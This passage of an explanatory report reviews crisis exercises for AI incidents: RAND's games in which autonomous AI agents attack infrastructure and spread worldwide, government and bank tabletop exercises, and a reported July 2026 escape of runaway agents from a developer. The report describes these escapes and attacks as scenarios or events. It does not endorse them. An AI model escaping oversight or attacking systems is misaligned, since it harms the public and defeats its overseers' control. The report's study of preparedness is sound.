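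Which firms a test covers may matter most. The American test did not cover Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, and none of the tests described here covers frontier developers. A supervisor can ask a bank what it would do if its AI supplier withdrew a model, but only the supplier knows how long a safe replacement would take. If 30 banks each assume that the developer will help them first, all 30 can pass, for the same reason that the three funds did.

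## How companies and governments rehearse an incident

Organisations rehearse their decisions in tabletop exercises to find problems that a stress test would miss. A stress test can estimate how much cash a bank would need during a payment outage, but not whether anyone could reach the person who has to sign for the emergency loan.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

The organisers decide what they want to test and give each participant a role, often their own job. A facilitator describes the opening situation and then adds pieces of news, called injects, at set times. Note-takers record what the participants decide, how long they take and what they could not find out.

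A morning's exercise for the imaginary bank from the earlier sections might look like this:

| Exercise clock | Time in the scenario | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Thursday, 8 a.m. | Card payments have stopped | Who tells customers, and what? |
| 9:45 | Thursday evening | News sites wrongly blame an escaped AI agent | Should the bank switch off its own AI services? |
| 10:30 | Friday noon | Companies have withdrawn $1 billion since the morning | Does the treasurer borrow from the central bank, and who signs? |
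| 11:15 | Saturday | The government orders the suspected model switched off | Who takes over the fraud checks? |

If a participant says "we would inform our customers," a good facilitator asks them to name the person who would write the message and the person who would approve it, and to explain how they would send it if the website were down.

Before they leave, participants usually discuss what went wrong. The organisers then write an after-action report, which should assign every problem an owner and a deadline. Most companies keep these reports private, but governments publish some. One example is *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), which covers a national exercise run by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA (2024) also offers financial firms a template for an exercise manual.

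In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response without carrying it out, so a manager can promise that the backup will be running by noon without anyone discovering that its password has expired. In a functional exercise, staff carry out at least some of the work. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that checklists and response plans are not enough and that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to expose their blind spots. Realistic exercises require money and staff time, though, and a tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find the more obvious gaps first.

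### RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises

The best-documented AI exercises come from the research institute RAND. Its Infinite Potential series consists of two-hour games about crises caused by advanced AI. Players need no preparation, so RAND can run the same scenario with many groups.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run had 11 to 14 participants, for a total of 50. They played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

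In the first of two turns, players learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The targets include self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Similar attacks are under way abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take control of factories, and they do not communicate.

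#### What the players chose

The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Runaway AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

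These responses are incompatible, because a government that spent the first week mobilising against China would struggle to win its cooperation in the second. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have entered.

All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted the government could. They did not know which systems were most exposed. Private companies own most of those systems, and some of the makers are foreign. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

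Two groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

#### What RAND concluded

Smith and colleagues identified three priorities: a way to analyse AI models and attacks quickly, infrastructure that can survive an attack, and a detailed response plan written beforehand. Players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing runaway AI.

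These are sensible wishes, but the exercises can't show that any of them would work. Each group got the same bad news in the second turn whatever it had decided in the first, so no decision succeeded or failed. The players were also less senior than their roles. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Only one of the four groups was all officials.

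The priorities also depend on the scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a different game, in which 119 participants faced a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Players ask for help with the threat they face, whether that means identifying an anonymous attacker or detecting a new virus, so a government can't use either list of priorities to decide how to divide its budget between the two.

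The Robot Insurgency scenario anticipated one feature of the July 2026 incident, in which people also learned only days later that the intruder was a set of runaway agents. But OpenAI identified the agents using evidence from its own systems, and a government team for analysing attacks would probably have needed its help to do the same. The ability that RAND's players most wanted therefore depends partly on what developers are required to disclose.

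#### Three European governments

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting the government's own mistake.

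In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Whatever influence the ministers had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use.

Participants spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. They had no independent way to judge the model's dangers, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations were too slow to help. Participants also found that specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad public warning or silence. A bank could apply that finding now by preparing one message for companies with wages to pay and another for everyone else.

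### The American exercise of June 2024 and its successors

On 13 June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency, according to CISA.

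The participants worked through a cyberattack on an AI system that other organisations depended on, whereas in July 2026 an AI carried out the intrusion. The main practical gain was modest. CISA learned whom to call at each company, and the companies learned whom to call in government, an official said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. CISA's announcement a day after the exercise included praise from ten of the companies, which could hardly have known by then whether it had changed anything.

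A second exercise later in 2024 tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. This time participants included critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It lists no third exercise in the series.

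Later exercises have come from other organisers:

- The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. Signs of foreign interference followed, according to IST's *Responding to the Unknown*.
- Members of the US House of Representatives took part in a war game about Taiwan in which China used AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reported on it the day after OpenAI's admission in July.
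- The G7's cyber expert group announced a cross-border exercise for 2026, according to an August notice from the Bank of Japan.

The G7's finance ministers and central bankers have also agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan on 16 October 2026, after a meeting in Bangkok. The exercises are meant to test how the financial system would cope with AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). Sellers's *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026) compared the planned scenarios to the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Officials had not set a date by mid-October, as EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) noted.

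### Private plans for the "day after"

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The executives think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or by October 2027 at the latest.

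The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut AI down but would face three obstacles: many legislators know little about the technology, a sudden halt to data centre construction could damage a fragile economy, and no government can recall the powerful models people have already downloaded. All three difficulties are real, but a company would also use them to argue against a shutdown.

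OpenAI confirmed that its teams run preparedness exercises for a range of scenarios. A spokesperson added that "these scenarios are not treated as inevitable". This is compatible with Curi's report that many leading researchers and executives privately believe a major incident is inevitable, because a company can plan for an event without taking an official view of its likelihood. Anthropic declined to comment.

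Mills reported two weeks later that the largest American banks were working out how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating during a large attack. Several had tested Anthropic's Mythos model early to learn what attackers might soon be able to do. The banks' most immediate advice to customers was not to give their passwords to AI agents.

#### Prudence or influence?

Ordinary prudence explains nearly all of the banks' planning. Mills pointed out that financial firms are required to plan for disasters and that failing to would be malpractice. The banks' reported plans also concern things they control.

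It explains less of what the AI companies are doing. After July 2026, OpenAI in particular would be negligent not to rehearse another escape. But Curi reported that the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation cannot pass now and want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. If Kingdon was right that laws passed after disasters consist largely of earlier drafts, this is the best time to influence them. The drug industry's success in 1962 shows how much an industry can gain from that influence.

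Both motives can be present, and lobbying of this kind isn't necessarily harmful. Legislators who have to write a law in a few weeks will need to understand the technology, and developers know it best. Much depends on whether the advice would bind the companies giving it. A developer that recommends outside checks on models in internal testing, which the July incident showed were missing, is accepting real limits on its own work, while one that mostly warns about freely downloadable models is asking Congress to restrict its competitors. None of the companies appears to have published its plans, so outsiders can't tell which kind of advice legislators are getting.

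### Rehearsing in separate rooms

No public exercise appears to have brought AI developers, financial authorities and elected politicians together, though a classified one may have done so. The participants CISA named in June 2024 included many technology companies but no bank or financial supervisor. RAND invited Treasury officials to its American games, but its players came from government and research organisations rather than AI companies. Members of Congress practised for a war over Taiwan, and the G7 plan comes from finance ministries and central banks. Mills found it unclear how far the federal government had planned for a crisis that is both political and financial.

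The separation matters because each group's plan relies on the others. In the payment scenario, a dispute about the cause cost the bank far more than any other part of the crisis. An AI developer worried about lawsuits might say as little as possible during the same week. The bank and the developer could each rehearse their own part perfectly and discover the conflict only in a real attack.

Officials may also lack the knowledge to write a realistic scenario. The Federal Reserve helped summon bank chiefs to the urgent meeting about Mythos in April 2026, but had no access to the model for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Some of the banks it was warning could already test the model.

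### Do rehearsals improve the response?

The best-known test of such rehearsals came from a pandemic. Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China, and 586,000 Americans died. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and shortages of masks and other equipment that American factories could not quickly produce.

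Covid-19 reached the United States three months later, and the government had not fixed the problems the exercise had identified. Hospitals ran short of masks, states competed for supplies, and federal agencies again disagreed about who was in charge.

Three months was very little time, so Crimson Contagion alone is not a fair test. Britain's influenza exercise, Cygnus, took place in October 2016 and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic. More than three years later, officials had not carried out many of its recommendations. The two exercises suggest that the weak point is acting on the findings, though both are famous because a pandemic followed, and nobody can say how much worse the response would have been without them.

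Financial exercises offer a more encouraging case. In the mid-2010s, American banks and officials ran a set of cyber exercises called the Hamilton series. One lesson was that if an attacker destroyed a bank's records, the bank might have no quick way to give customers access to their money. The industry responded by creating Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which banks store a protected copy of their account data every night. It has not yet been used in any publicly known attack, so its value in a crisis is unproven.

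The difference probably arose because banks could build and pay for the backup scheme themselves, while the health department needed money from Congress and cooperation from 50 states. If so, the imaginary bank's exercise is likely to be useful, because its managers can lodge bonds with the central bank the following week. An exercise that reveals the lack of a legal power to stop a runaway agent is less likely to lead to a quick fix.

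#### Controlled studies

A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants in health emergency exercises tended to gain knowledge and confidence, but there was little evidence on how they later performed in real emergencies. Confidence is a poor substitute for evidence of performance, because a team that wrongly feels ready may be slower to ask for help.

Comparing organisations that rehearse with those that don't has another flaw, because well-run organisations are more likely to rehearse. If banks with frequent exercises recovered faster from the PHP emergency of October 2026, better management could explain both the exercises and the faster recovery.

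There is better evidence that role-play helps people predict reactions. Kesten Green, a New Zealand researcher, published an experiment in 2002 based on six real conflicts whose outcomes the participants did not know. People who read a description and gave their opinion predicted the decision correctly 28 per cent of the time. Specialists in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, were correct 37 per cent of the time. When groups acted out the conflict, 64 per cent of their outcomes matched the real decision.

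Those conflicts involved a few parties with a short list of possible decisions, so the method would probably do worse on an AI incident. The result also depended on having people play the opposing sides. RAND's players were all on the same side, and a facilitator supplied everything else that happened. An exercise meant to predict how a developer, a bank and a senator would respond to one another needs someone in each role.

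Exercises can also test the tools that people use in them. In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 surgical teams through 106 simulated emergencies and randomly chose which ones each team would handle with a checklist. Teams missed 6 per cent of the essential steps with the checklist and 23 per cent without it. Smith and colleagues have suggested giving future players a ready-made playbook or a way to identify the attacker. RAND could run a similar test by assigning that help at random.

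Such a test would need many more games. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the groups without a playbook reach a workable decision in time, compared with 80 per cent of those with one. Researchers would need about 39 groups of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 12 players in each group, that is more than 900 people, compared with 50 in the four Robot Insurgency runs. Letting every group play two different scenarios, one with the playbook and one without, would reduce the number of people needed, as it did for the surgeons.
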